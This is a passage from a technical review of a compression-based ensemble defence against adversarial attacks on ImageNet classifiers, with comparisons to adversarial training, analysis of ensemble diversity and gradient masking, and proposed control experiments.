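|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 15 | 12.14 | 60.90% | 43.46% | 55.45% | 30.28% |
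| Free | 92 | 52.20 | 64.37% | 43.31% | 60.42% | 31.22% |
| Combined loss | 14 | 11.51 | 65.10% | 40.06% | 64.02% | 28.43% |
| Combined loss | 28 | 22.11 | 63.10% | 42.23% | 63.01% | 30.89% |

At ε = 2, training for 14 epochs with the combined loss gave 4.2 points higher clean accuracy than Fast and 3.4 points lower accuracy under PGD, in about the same time. After 28 epochs, the network was less accurate than Free on both measures but took less than half as long to train. The results look better at ε = 4, where the 28-epoch network beat Fast by 7.6 points on clean images and 0.6 points under PGD. Zhang and Gao conclude that their method matches Free in much less time.

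### Whether the comparison is fair

The rows for Fast and Free match a table by Wong and colleagues to the last digit, even in the training hours, so Zhang and Gao almost certainly copied the figures instead of training the networks again. However, they list 15 epochs for Free, while Wong and colleagues ran it for 92, which is 23 passes through the data with each batch used four times.

This makes the training times hard to compare. Wong and colleagues used four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, while the hardware behind the other rows is unknown. They timed Fast at 12.14 hours with lower-precision arithmetic and Free at 52.20 hours without it. With lower-precision arithmetic, Free took 38.76 hours. The times for the combined loss also leave out the training of M, whereas Fast and Free started from random weights. If 11.51 hours is the time for one network in the chain, all seven took about 81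 hours, longer than Free.

Zhang and Gao estimate that their training needs slightly less computation than Fast. But the two should need about the same computation per image, because the full combined loss takes two passes through the network and so does Fast (one to find the perturbation and one to update the weights).

The clean accuracies are also hard to compare. M appears to be the ResNet that scored 65.4% before fine-tuning, although the paper does not name the network used for this table. Shafahi and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 that reached 76.0%, and the ResNet of Das and colleagues started at 75.6%. The drop from 65.4% to 65.1% may be small because the network started about 10 points below its usual level and had less accuracy to lose. Free lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 64.4% in the tests by Shafahi and colleagues, yet its final accuracy was only 0.7 points below that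 of the combined loss.

Fast and Free are designed mainly to save time, so they are not the most robust options. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on two-step PGD images at ε = 4. It classified 64.1% of clean images correctly and 36.4% of images from 50-step PGD. The model trained for 14 epochs with the combined loss has almost the same clean accuracy (64.0%) but only 28.4% accuracy under PGD. The two-step training took about 174 hours, so the combined loss may still suit a developer with little computing time.

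### Why weak attacks in training do not justify random noise

Zhang and Gao chose noise partly because Fast had shown that a defender can train on a weak attack, and they asked why not use something even simpler. But Wong and colleagues' results show that a small change can easily ruin weak-attack training. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, tested at ε = 8/255, they varied only the starting point and the step size.

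| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start at zero, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

All four versions compute a gradient for every image, but two of them gave no protection. The random start helps because it exposes the network to perturbations of many sizes, whereas starting at zero moves almost every pixel by exactly ε. No version used noise without the gradient step, so the experiment doesn't show that noise can replace the attack.

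Wong and colleagues call the failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero during training, while the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on. Zhang and Gao use the same name for a different problem, a gain in robustness that comes with lower clean accuracy. The two failed networks in the table above instead have some of the highest clean accuracies. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline to check whether other methods overcome the failure Wong and colleagues describe.

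### Gray-box and black-box results

Zhang and Gao tested the five-network system on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the gray-box test, they computed every perturbation on M. They compared their system with three ways of cleaning an image: JPEG at quality 75; feature distillation (FD), a form of JPEG with a quantisation table redesigned to remove perturbations; and total variance minimisation (TVM), which smooths the image. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

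| Gray-box attack | No defence | JPEG 75 | FD | TVM | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 58.2 | 66.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 17.5 | 41.1 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 56.4 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 14.4 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 13.2 | 21.1 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 28.2 |
| I-FGSM, ε = 2 | 15.1 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 68.0 |
| I-FGSM, ε = 3 | 12.4 | 51.6 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 65.2 |
| I-FGSM, ε = 4 | 9.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
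| DeepFool | 9.7 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 67.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.3 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 65.4 |

The five networks did best in every row. They raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points, while the other defences lowered it by 5 to 7. They beat the next best defence by 9 to 12 points against most FGSM and I-FGSM attacks, and by 5.5 points against FGSM at ε = 8.

Part of this lead is unrelated to attacks, since the five networks were 6 points ahead of JPEG without any attack. Against Carlini-Wagner, they led JPEG by 5.1 points, so compression provided most of the defense there, and the five networks mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that it causes. Against I-FGSM at ε = 4, the lead grew to 14.8 points, more than the difference on clean images can explain.

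For the black-box test, they computed the perturbations on a 101-layer ResNet and applied them to the 50-layer one. They added TI-FGSM and DI-FGSM, two attacks designed to transfer well between networks. TI-FGSM optimizes perturbations to work even when the image shifts, and DI-FGSM optimizes them to work under random changes to the input.

| Black-box attack | No defence | JPEG 75 | FD | TVM | Five networks |
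|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 62.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 34.6 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 42.9 | 50.7 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 25.3 | 28.7 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 34.9 |
| I-FGSM, ε = 2 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 62.0 |
| I-FGSM, ε = 3 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| I-FGSM, ε = 4 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 55.7 | 66.7 |
| TI-FGSM, ε = 2 | 56.1 | 52.9 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| TI-FGSM, ε = 4 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
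| DI-FGSM, ε = 2 | 45.6 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 |
| DI-FGSM, ε = 4 | 38.4 | 42.3 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 45.3 |

The advantage almost disappears against the two attacks built to transfer. Under TI-FGSM, the five networks were slightly less accurate than a single network with no defence, and under DI-FGSM they did about as well as TVM. Zhang and Gao suggest that TI-FGSM may be counterproductive at low strength. They did not test TI-FGSM at ε = 8 or above because such perturbations are easy to see, although they used ε = 8 for FGSM.

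### The white-box result

In the white-box test, Zhang and Gao attacked an Inception-v4 network with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients. They ran the attack for 1,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | No defence | JPEG 75 | FD | TVM | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 74% | 73% | 74% | 78% |
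| BPDA | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 60% |

They credit the result to using several models, arguing that an attacker would struggle to find one smooth function that imitates five different transformations at once.

### Figures that do not fit together

The five networks were more accurate under two of the attacks than on clean images, scoring 68.0% under I-FGSM at ε = 2 and 67.1% under DeepFool, compared with 66.5% on clean images. With 50,000 test images, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

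One possible cause is the label that the attack tries to move the image away from. Zhang and Gao write their attack formulas with the correct label, but CleverHans, the software package they used, can use the network's own prediction instead. When that prediction is wrong, the attack pushes the image away from a wrong label and sometimes onto the right one. This would also explain why M, the undefended network, still classified 9.7% of DeepFool images correctly, even though DeepFool keeps going until the predicted label changes. M got 34.6% of the clean images wrong, and if DeepFool pushed 28% of those onto the correct label, M's accuracy would be 9.7%. One way to test this explanation is to report results separately for the images that M classified correctly before the attack and those it got wrong.

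It doesn't account for the black-box result under I-FGSM, where accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.7% as the perturbation doubled in size. A larger perturbation should reduce accuracy more. The undefended network's accuracy barely changed over the same range.

Zhang and Gao also remark that M50 performs badly on original images, which is surprising because originals have nine tenths of the weight in every round of its training. Das and colleagues saw the same pattern, but they trained on compressed images alone. M50's result is possible because compressed copies can dominate the update early in fine-tuning, and shared batch normalisation can harm accuracy on originals. Alternatively, the training code could have given the originals less weight than the formula does. Repeating M50's training at ξ = 0.9 and at ξ = 0 would show which explanation is more likely.

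The comparison with Fast and Free contains another discrepancy. After 14 epochs of training with the combined loss, clean accuracy is 65.10% at ε = 2 and 64.02% at ε = 4. The combined loss uses no adversarial images, so ε should affect only the test, and a single network would have the same clean accuracy at both values. The two figures evidently come from different networks. Perhaps the network for ε = 4 was trained with stronger noise or a different quantisation step, but the paper mentions no change.

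Most importantly, Zhang and Gao do not say whether they compressed the images during the PGD test. The supplement has a diagram of a single network in which test images are compressed first, but nothing indicates that the diagram describes this test. For Fast and Free, PGD attacked the network directly, without compression.

If the model trained with the combined loss was given the same test, its 40% accuracy is remarkable. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Shafahi and colleagues had 0.05% accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 2. Reaching 40% with a tenth of the weight on compressed, lightly noised copies would contradict the calculation that such noise changes the loss far less than an attack of the same size does. Compression at test time is a simpler explanation, because JPEG alone gave 57.1% accuracy against I-FGSM at ε = 2 in the gray-box test. If that explanation is right, the table compares a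 compressed input with an uncompressed one and shows little about training.

### Separating the possible causes

The system differs from an undefended network in at least five ways: extra training, compressed copies, noise, compression at test time and the use of several networks. One plot in the paper helps separate some of their effects. Zhang and Gao tested each of the eight networks on the same I-FGSM images, compressed at eight qualities. As the compression became heavier, all the fine-tuned networks did better than M. The networks were tested individually with the same compression, so some of the benefit comes from fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning may only recover the accuracy that M loses on compressed images, and the plot cannot show which part of the fine-tuning matters.

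Six runs would be enough to answer most of this. All the fine-tuned networks should start from M and be trained with the same learning rate and number of updates.

| Run | Second image | Clean weight ξ | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No fine-tuning | – | – | Baseline |
| 2 | None | 1 | Run 1 | Extra training |
| 3 | Compressed | 0.9 | Run 2 | Compressed copies |
| 4 | Noised | 0.9 | Run 2 | Noise |
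| 5 | Compressed, then noised | 0.9 | Run 2 | The combined loss |
| 6 | Compressed, then noised | 0 | Run 5 | Keeping the originals |

Each network needs its own attack, both with and without compression of the incoming images. With compression, the attack should run twice, once without accounting for the compression and once with gradients computed through it. The difference between runs 5 and 2 on uncompressed images is the most useful figure because it shows whether the combined loss makes the network itself harder to fool.

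The chain needs its own control, a network fine-tuned from M directly at quality 30 for the same total number of epochs as M30 received over all seven rounds. If this network performs as well as M30, the intermediate qualities are unnecessary.

To test the ensemble, the experimenter can compare three systems that compress the incoming image at the same five settings. The first uses M for all five, the second uses five networks from run 2 trained with different random seeds, and the third uses M, M90, M70, M50 and M30. If the first did nearly as well as the third, most of the benefit would come from compressing the image at several settings.

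These experiments require only modest compute. If 11.5 hours is the time for one network, the five fine-tuning runs take about 58 hours on the original hardware, not much more than the 52 hours for one Free network.

### Code and later work

Zhang and Gao wrote that they would release their code, but no public release or independent replication appears to have followed. Later work on compression, such as the papers by Salamah and colleagues and Räber and colleagues, does not seem to have adopted their weighted loss.

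Anyone replicating the method would therefore have to start from the published description and work out the missing details by trial and error. The comparison methods, Fast and Free, are easier to reproduce because Wong and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues published their code. An experimenter could so train Fast, Free and the combined loss on the same machine, from the same starting network, and attack all three in the same way.

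## Whether the weight makes the trained models differ

The one reason Zhang and Gao give for setting the clean weight to 0.9 is "to achieve diversity of networks' parameters". Their system needs some kind of diversity, since five networks are no safer than one if the same perturbation fools them all. But they did not measure how much their networks differed, and nothing in their loss rewards a difference. In a simple model of training, a clean weight of 0.9 brings the networks closer together.

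### A quadratic model

Near its lowest point, a smooth loss is shaped like a bowl. Suppose the clean loss is ½h‖θ − θ₀‖² plus a constant, so that it is lowest at the weights θ₀, and the transformed loss at quality q is ½h‖θ − θ_q‖² plus a constant. The number h is the curvature, or steepness of the bowl, and is the same for both. At the minimum of the combined loss the gradient is zero:

ξh(θ − θ₀) + (1 − ξ)h(θ − θ_q) = 0

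which gives

θ = ξθ₀ + (1 − ξ)θ_q

All the networks share the clean loss, so a larger clean weight ξ pulls them towards the same point. For two networks trained at qualities a and b, the ξθ₀ terms cancel, leaving a distance of (1 − ξ)‖θ_a − θ_b‖ between the networks. If the minima of the two transformed losses are 4 units apart, the networks are 4 units apart at ξ = 0, 2 at ξ = 0.5 and 0.4 at ξ = 0.9.

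The clean and transformed losses probably differ in curvature. If the transformed losses are c times as curved as the clean loss, the factor 1 − ξ becomes (1 − ξ)c / (ξ + (1 − ξ)c).

| Clean weight ξ | Distance, equal curvature | Distance, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 |

When the transformed losses are steeper, the clean loss has less influence, but the distance between the networks still shrinks as ξ rises. In a real network, the curvature also varies with direction. Changing some combinations of network weights hardly affects the clean loss, and along those directions the networks can end up as far apart at ξ = 0.9 as at ξ = 0.

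A heavier clean weight can even increase the distance between the trained networks if the two transformed losses differ in curvature. Suppose both losses are lowest at the same point, 4 units from θ₀, but one is as curved as the clean loss and the other is nine times as curved. At ξ = 0 both networks reach that point, so the distance between them is zero. At ξ = 0.9 they stop 0.4 and 2 units from θ₀, so they are 1.6 apart. Zhang and Gao's claim could hold in such a case, but only if the minima for different qualities lie close together. Das and colleagues trained networks at ξ = 0, and each did best at the quality it was trained on, which suggests that the minima are distinct.

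The claim still fails if fine-tuning stops early. With equal curvature, plain gradient descent from θ₀ covers the same fraction of the way to the minimum at every clean weight, so all the distances shrink by the same factor.

Zhang and Gao also start each network from the previous one, which adds some distance unrelated to compression. Suppose each round of fine-tuning covers half of the remaining distance to a common target that starts 4 units away. After one round, the quality-90 network has moved 2 units. After seven rounds, the quality-30 network has moved 3.97 units. The two are almost 2 units apart although they have the same target. A heavier clean weight shrinks this gap too, because it moves the target closer to θ₀. The random order of the training images adds further distance, even at ξ = 1, and could account for most of the measured distance at ξ = 0.9.

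A better argument for 0.9 is that it keeps every network accurate enough to be worth including. Suppose five networks vote, and the result is correct when at least three of them are right. If each is right on 65% of images and their errors are independent, the result is correct on 76%. If greater diversity lowers each network's accuracy to 55%, the result is correct on only 59%, less than a single network from the first group. However, this argument would justify 0.9 as a way to limit the loss of accuracy from diversity, while Zhang and Gao present it as the source of diversity.

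### Far apart in weights, wrong on the same images

Parameter diversity is how far apart the networks' weights are, and predictive diversity is how much their outputs and errors differ on the same images. Either can be large while the other is small. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes many weights but leaves the output the same for every image. A small change to the last layer's weights can alter many predictions.

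In ordinary ensembles, large distances between the networks' weights give little protection against an attacker. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained ensembles of small ResNets on CIFAR-10, starting each network from its own random weights, which normally leaves the trained networks far apart. Under a white-box PGD attack at ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, an ensemble of three had 1.1% accuracy and an ensemble of eight had 2.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people cannot see. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, even when they start from different weights.

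EMPIR is a more extreme case. This defence combines three networks, one that stores its weights and activations at full precision and two that store them in only a few bits. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

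*AdROD* (2026), a defence for the object detectors in self-driving cars, varies both the detectors' weights and their input images. One network generates the weights of several detectors from random vectors, and a score based on the correlation between those weights measures how much they differ. The same random vector also sets a transformation of the input image, so each detector learns to detect objects in its own version of the image. Zhang and Gao's system also varies the input, by pairing networks with different compression levels. Any diversity in its predictions may therefore come from the compression and not from the weights.

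The networks' gradients with respect to the image determine how well an attack on one works on the others. If n networks have gradients of length G at right angles to one another, an attacker with an L2 limit of ε who targets one network raises its loss by εG, to first order, and leaves the other losses unchanged. But an attacker who knows all n networks can follow the average gradient, which has length G/√n, and raise every network's loss by εG/√n. With five networks, each loss rises 45% as much as it would if that network were attacked alone, and a perturbation 2.2 times as large makes up the difference. Gradients at right angles can therefore stop an attack computed on one network from affecting the others, but they only moderately weaken an attack on the whole ensemble.

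### The regulariser that Zhang and Gao cite

Zhang and Gao support their claim by citing *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). But the method in that paper acts on the networks' predictions, through the probabilities they give to wrong classes. The networks should all predict the right class but differ in which class they rank second, so that a perturbation that pushes one network towards "cat" does not push the others the same way.

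For each training image, Pang and colleagues take the output of every network, remove the probability of the correct label, and scale the remaining vector to length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix M, and the ensemble diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM)

This determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two networks it equals 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if the networks divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they assign it to entirely different wrong classes. In one of the paper's examples, a network gives a picture of a dog 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 each for "car", "frog" and "ship". The vector of a second network that gave 0.1 each to "plane", "truck" and "cat" would be at right angles to the first network's vector.

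Training minimises the sum of the networks' cross-entropy losses minus the term

α H(F) + β log(ED)

where F is the average of the networks' outputs and H is the entropy. The entropy part is essential. Without it, Pang and colleagues prove, the ideal solution gives the correct label a probability of 1, and the diversity part has nothing left to act on. With it, the ideal probability p of the correct label satisfies

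1/p = (α/K) log(p(C − 1)/(1 − p))

for K networks and C classes. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment α was 2, with three networks and ten classes, which gives p ≈ 0.59. Each network would then ideally put the remaining 0.41 on three wrong classes of its own.

Pang and colleagues train all the networks at once, so each can adjust to the others' outputs, and their loss includes a term that compares the networks. Zhang and Gao's training has neither feature.

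On CIFAR-10, the error of Pang and colleagues' individual networks rose from between 8.3% and 8.7% to between 9.3% and 9.9%, while the ensemble's error fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%. The white-box results looked much stronger.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

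Most of the gain came from the entropy part, which makes the average prediction less confident. Pang and colleagues report that this part alone also raised the measured diversity, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of confidence and diversity.

The gain disappeared under a better attack. Pang and colleagues ran PGD for 10 steps of ε/10 each, which is barely enough to cross the permitted range once. Tramèr and colleagues tested the published networks at ε = 0.01, changing only the attack.

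| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as first run | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack on the images that were left | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily perturbed image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the edge of the wrong class towards the original. These results appeared in 2020, a year before Zhang and Gao cited the method to support their choice of weight.

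### Training networks to have different weaknesses

DVERGE, a method by Yang and colleagues, directly targets the weaknesses that networks in an ensemble share. It starts with two training images, such as a cat and a ship. For one network, it searches for a small change to the ship image that makes a chosen layer respond as it does to the cat image. A person still sees a ship, but that network tends to classify the altered image as a cat. DVERGE then trains the other networks to classify the altered image as a ship. It repeats this for every pair of networks, so each learns to ignore the cues that fool the others.

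The DVERGE loss has the same form as the combined loss at ξ = 0, with altered images in place of compressed ones. Yang and colleagues drop the clean loss because the altered ship image is so close to the original. DVERGE differs from compression mainly in that it computes the altered image from another network's weakness.

In an ensemble of three networks, only 3 to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one network at ε = 0.03 also fooled another. The figure was 60 to 70% with Pang and colleagues' regulariser. With GAL, an earlier method that penalises similar gradient directions, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks.

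Yang and colleagues then attacked whole ensembles. In the black-box columns below, an image counts as correct only if the ensemble classifies all 30 perturbed versions of it correctly. They computed these versions on separate, ordinarily trained ensembles. Each row is for an ensemble of eight networks.

| Training | Clean | Black-box, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
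| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

DVERGE almost stops attacks from spreading between networks, but an attacker who can see the whole ensemble still succeeds on most images at ε = 0.03, as we would expect from the calculation with the average gradient. Black-box accuracy also depends on which substitute the attacker uses. It fell from 65.0% to 32.0% when the perturbations came from other ensembles trained with DVERGE. Training three networks with DVERGE took 10.5 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary training and 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

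An average over pairs of networks can hide a weak pair. When Yang and colleagues allowed larger changes while training an ensemble of five networks, most pairs became more independent, but 79% of the perturbations computed on the second network fooled the fourth.

### Why unaligned gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021), short for "transferability reduced smooth", gives a theoretical reason why GAL's approach is not enough. If their class boundaries are jagged enough, two networks can have nearly the same boundaries even though their gradients point in different directions almost everywhere. An attacker who crosses one boundary then also crosses the other. Low gradient similarity limits transfer only if the networks are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly between nearby images.

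The paper proves an upper bound on the chance that an attack towards a chosen wrong label fools both networks:

(R₁ + R₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the networks' average clean losses, ℓ is the smallest loss either network assigns to the attacker's label on an unperturbed image, and B is the maximum length of their gradients. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients, and β is the fastest rate at which either gradient changes. The bound holds when ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

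At least in this bound, shrinking the gradients has a larger effect than changing their directions. As an illustration, let R₁ + R₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 3, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.1. With identical gradient directions (S = 1), the bound is 22%. Making the gradients perpendicular (S = 0) lowers it to 17%, while keeping the directions identical and halving B lowers it to 11%.

The training method follows the theory. For each pair of networks it adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

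λ₁ |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ₂ max(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image. The maximum runs over all images within a small distance of the training image, and PGD searches for it. The absolute value in the first penalty matters because, without it, training would favour exactly opposite gradients, and the two networks would contradict each other.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks.

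| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity penalty, and gradient length at the training image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Both penalties of *TRS* | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |

The similarity penalty alone gave 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack but 0% under 50 steps of PGD, a typical sign of gradient masking. The penalty would have looked successful if judged only by the angle between gradients.

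However, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on ensembles, reports that making networks smoother by lowering their Lipschitz constants (the maximum rate at which a network's output can change with its input) increases each one's robustness but also makes them more alike, so more attacks transfer between them. This is compatible with the *TRS* finding, because that method also penalises similarity. In Zhang and Gao's system, all the networks learn from the same kind of noise, and if that noise makes them smoother, it may also make them less diverse.

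LOTOS, the remedy in the thesis, does act on the parameters, by training corresponding layers of the networks to be orthogonal to one another. The thesis reports less transfer and better robustness to black-box attacks. Differences in parameters can therefore help when training favors those that change how the layers respond to an image, but giving clean images more weight does not favor such differences.

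*DRIFT* (2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a set of filters to put in front of it, with a loss that makes the gradients through different filters diverge. It reports better results on ImageNet networks than earlier transformation-based defences, including under BPDA, the attack Zhang and Gao used in their white-box test. If these results hold up, a single network behind several well-chosen filters could provide the diversity that Zhang and Gao seek from five sets of weights. *CEAR* (2026) trains its networks for both diversity and smoothness, but it also adds noise to their outputs at test time to obscure the gradients, so some of its robustness may come from gradient masking rather than diversity.

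### Measurements that would settle the claim

An experimenter can test whether the clean weight makes the trained models differ by training networks at several compression qualities for each weight and taking four measurements on every pair. All the networks should start from the same trained network, rather than each starting from the previous one, and get the same number of updates. The test images should stay uncompressed at first, because compressing them differently for each network would make even identical networks disagree.

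The distance between the trained networks' weights directly tests whether ξ makes the models differ. Batch normalisation cancels the overall scale of the weights in the layer before it, so the experimenter should scale the weights of each such layer to a fixed length before comparing networks. The distance between two networks trained at the same quality with different random seeds measures the difference due to chance. If the curvature is equal, the distance beyond that level should be ten times smaller at ξ = 0.9 than at ξ = 0. A peak in this distance near ξ = 0.9 would support Zhang and Gao.

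Disagreement is the share of images to which two networks give different labels. It rises when either network gets worse, so the share of images that both get wrong is more informative. Two networks with 65% accuracy would both be wrong on about 12% of images if their errors were independent, and on 35% if their errors were identical.

Gradient alignment is the average absolute cosine between two networks' gradients with respect to the image. The results for the similarity penalty show why the experimenter should measure alignment on both clean and perturbed images and record the gradients' lengths.

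The transfer rate comes closest to measuring what a defender cares about. The experimenter computes perturbations on one network and keeps the images that both networks classified correctly beforehand and that now fool the first. The transfer rate is the fraction of these that also fool the second. Repeating this for each ordered pair of networks gives a table, in which the highest entry deserves as much attention as the average. The experimenter should then attack the whole ensemble, because such an attack can succeed even when transfer between pairs is low.

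If the distance between the networks' parameters rose with ξ but the transfer rate stayed the same, Zhang and Gao would be right about the parameters, but the added distance would make no difference to an attacker. If the transfer rate fell at ξ = 0.9 while the parameters moved closer together, ξ would be useful for a different reason from the one they give.

The experiment is feasible on small photographs. Yang and colleagues trained three small ResNets for 200 epochs in one hour on a single graphics card. Testing every combination of seven clean weights, four compression qualities and three seeds requires 84 networks. Training them would take about 28 hours at that rate, or 56 if computing two losses per image doubles the time.

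## How to test whether the robustness is real

A classifier may keep its accuracy under attack because no small perturbation fools it, or because the attacker's search missed the perturbations that do. The rounding step in compression removes the gradient that most attacks follow, so a failed search is a serious possibility.

### Why rounding hides the gradient

The rounding step in JPEG compression has a derivative of zero except at the points where its output jumps, where the derivative is undefined. Gradient software multiplies the derivatives of successive operations, so this zero makes the gradient zero for every pixel, and FGSM and PGD leave the image where it started. An evaluator who runs PGD through an ordinary JPEG encoder may therefore record high accuracy even if the classifier isn't robust. Salamah and colleagues replaced rounding with a smooth function for this reason.

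This is a form of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it. Rounding removes the gradient or makes it wrong. Random choices at test time change the gradient from one run to the next. Long chains of processing make it vanish or explode. SHIELD rounds coefficients and also picks a random compression quality for each block, so an attacker has to deal with both problems. Zhang and Gao's system adds noise only in training, so an attacker has to deal only with the rounding.

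### How an attacker gets the gradient back

BPDA, the attack that Zhang and Gao used in their white-box test, comes from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the real compression to compute the network's output and replaces it with a smooth function only when computing the gradient. If C is the compression and f the classifier, the simplest replacement treats C as if it returned its input unchanged:

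∇ₓ f(C(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at C(x)

Rounding preserves a perturbation on average, except where coefficients cluster near zero. The approximation is therefore poor mainly at high frequencies, where the attacker wastes part of the perturbation.

A closer approximation keeps the cosine transform and the quantisation table and replaces only the rounding. If z is a coefficient divided by its step and R(z) is the nearest integer, one common choice is

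R(z) + (z − R(z))³

The differentiable approximation of rounding has slope 3(z − R(z))², where R(z) is z rounded to the nearest integer. The slope is zero in the middle of a rounding interval and 0.75 at the edge, so the gradient gives more weight to coefficients that a small change can move across a boundary. An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the compression and compute the gradient through that network.

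Each of these gradients is slightly wrong, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The attack still has to use the real compression in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

If a defence makes random choices, the attacker samples them several times at every step and averages the gradients. With a single sample, the perturbation partly fits a choice that the system will not repeat. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, but when Tramèr and colleagues added the averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 15% at ε = 8/255.

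### How compression defences have fared

*JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) described a working attack on JPEG-defended classifiers four years before Zhang and Gao published. The attack put a differentiable approximation of JPEG into the target network and combined several copies with different compression levels, so that the perturbation would survive a range of settings. Against a classifier defended by JPEG, it succeeded up to 691 times as often as the baseline attack. For the ratio to be that large, the baseline must have succeeded on less than 0.15% of images, so the figure mainly measures how badly an attack can fail when it ignores compression.

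A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the six, by Guo and colleagues, cleaned incoming images with JPEG compression and other transformations. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% with an average (root-mean-square) change of about 1.3 brightness levels. Adversarial training with PGD did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

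Tramèr and colleagues later broke a defence against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. The defence keeps only the largest cosine-transform coefficients of each image. Tramèr's team wrote this compression in differentiable form and ran a standard attack through it. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

### SHIELD under stronger attacks

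The most relevant re-test is of SHIELD, because its four networks came from one pretrained ResNet retrained on compressed images, much like Zhang and Gao's. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), who included several of SHIELD's designers, attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255, pushing each image towards the label that the system rated least likely. They used a differentiable version of JPEG, replaced SHIELD's random choice of compression quality with an average over the four qualities, and replaced the majority vote with an average of the networks' scores.

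| What the attacker knows | Correct label | Attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| Architecture and defence settings; trains four substitute networks | 21.4% | 0% |
| Defence settings and the weights of one of the four networks | 20.3% | – |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

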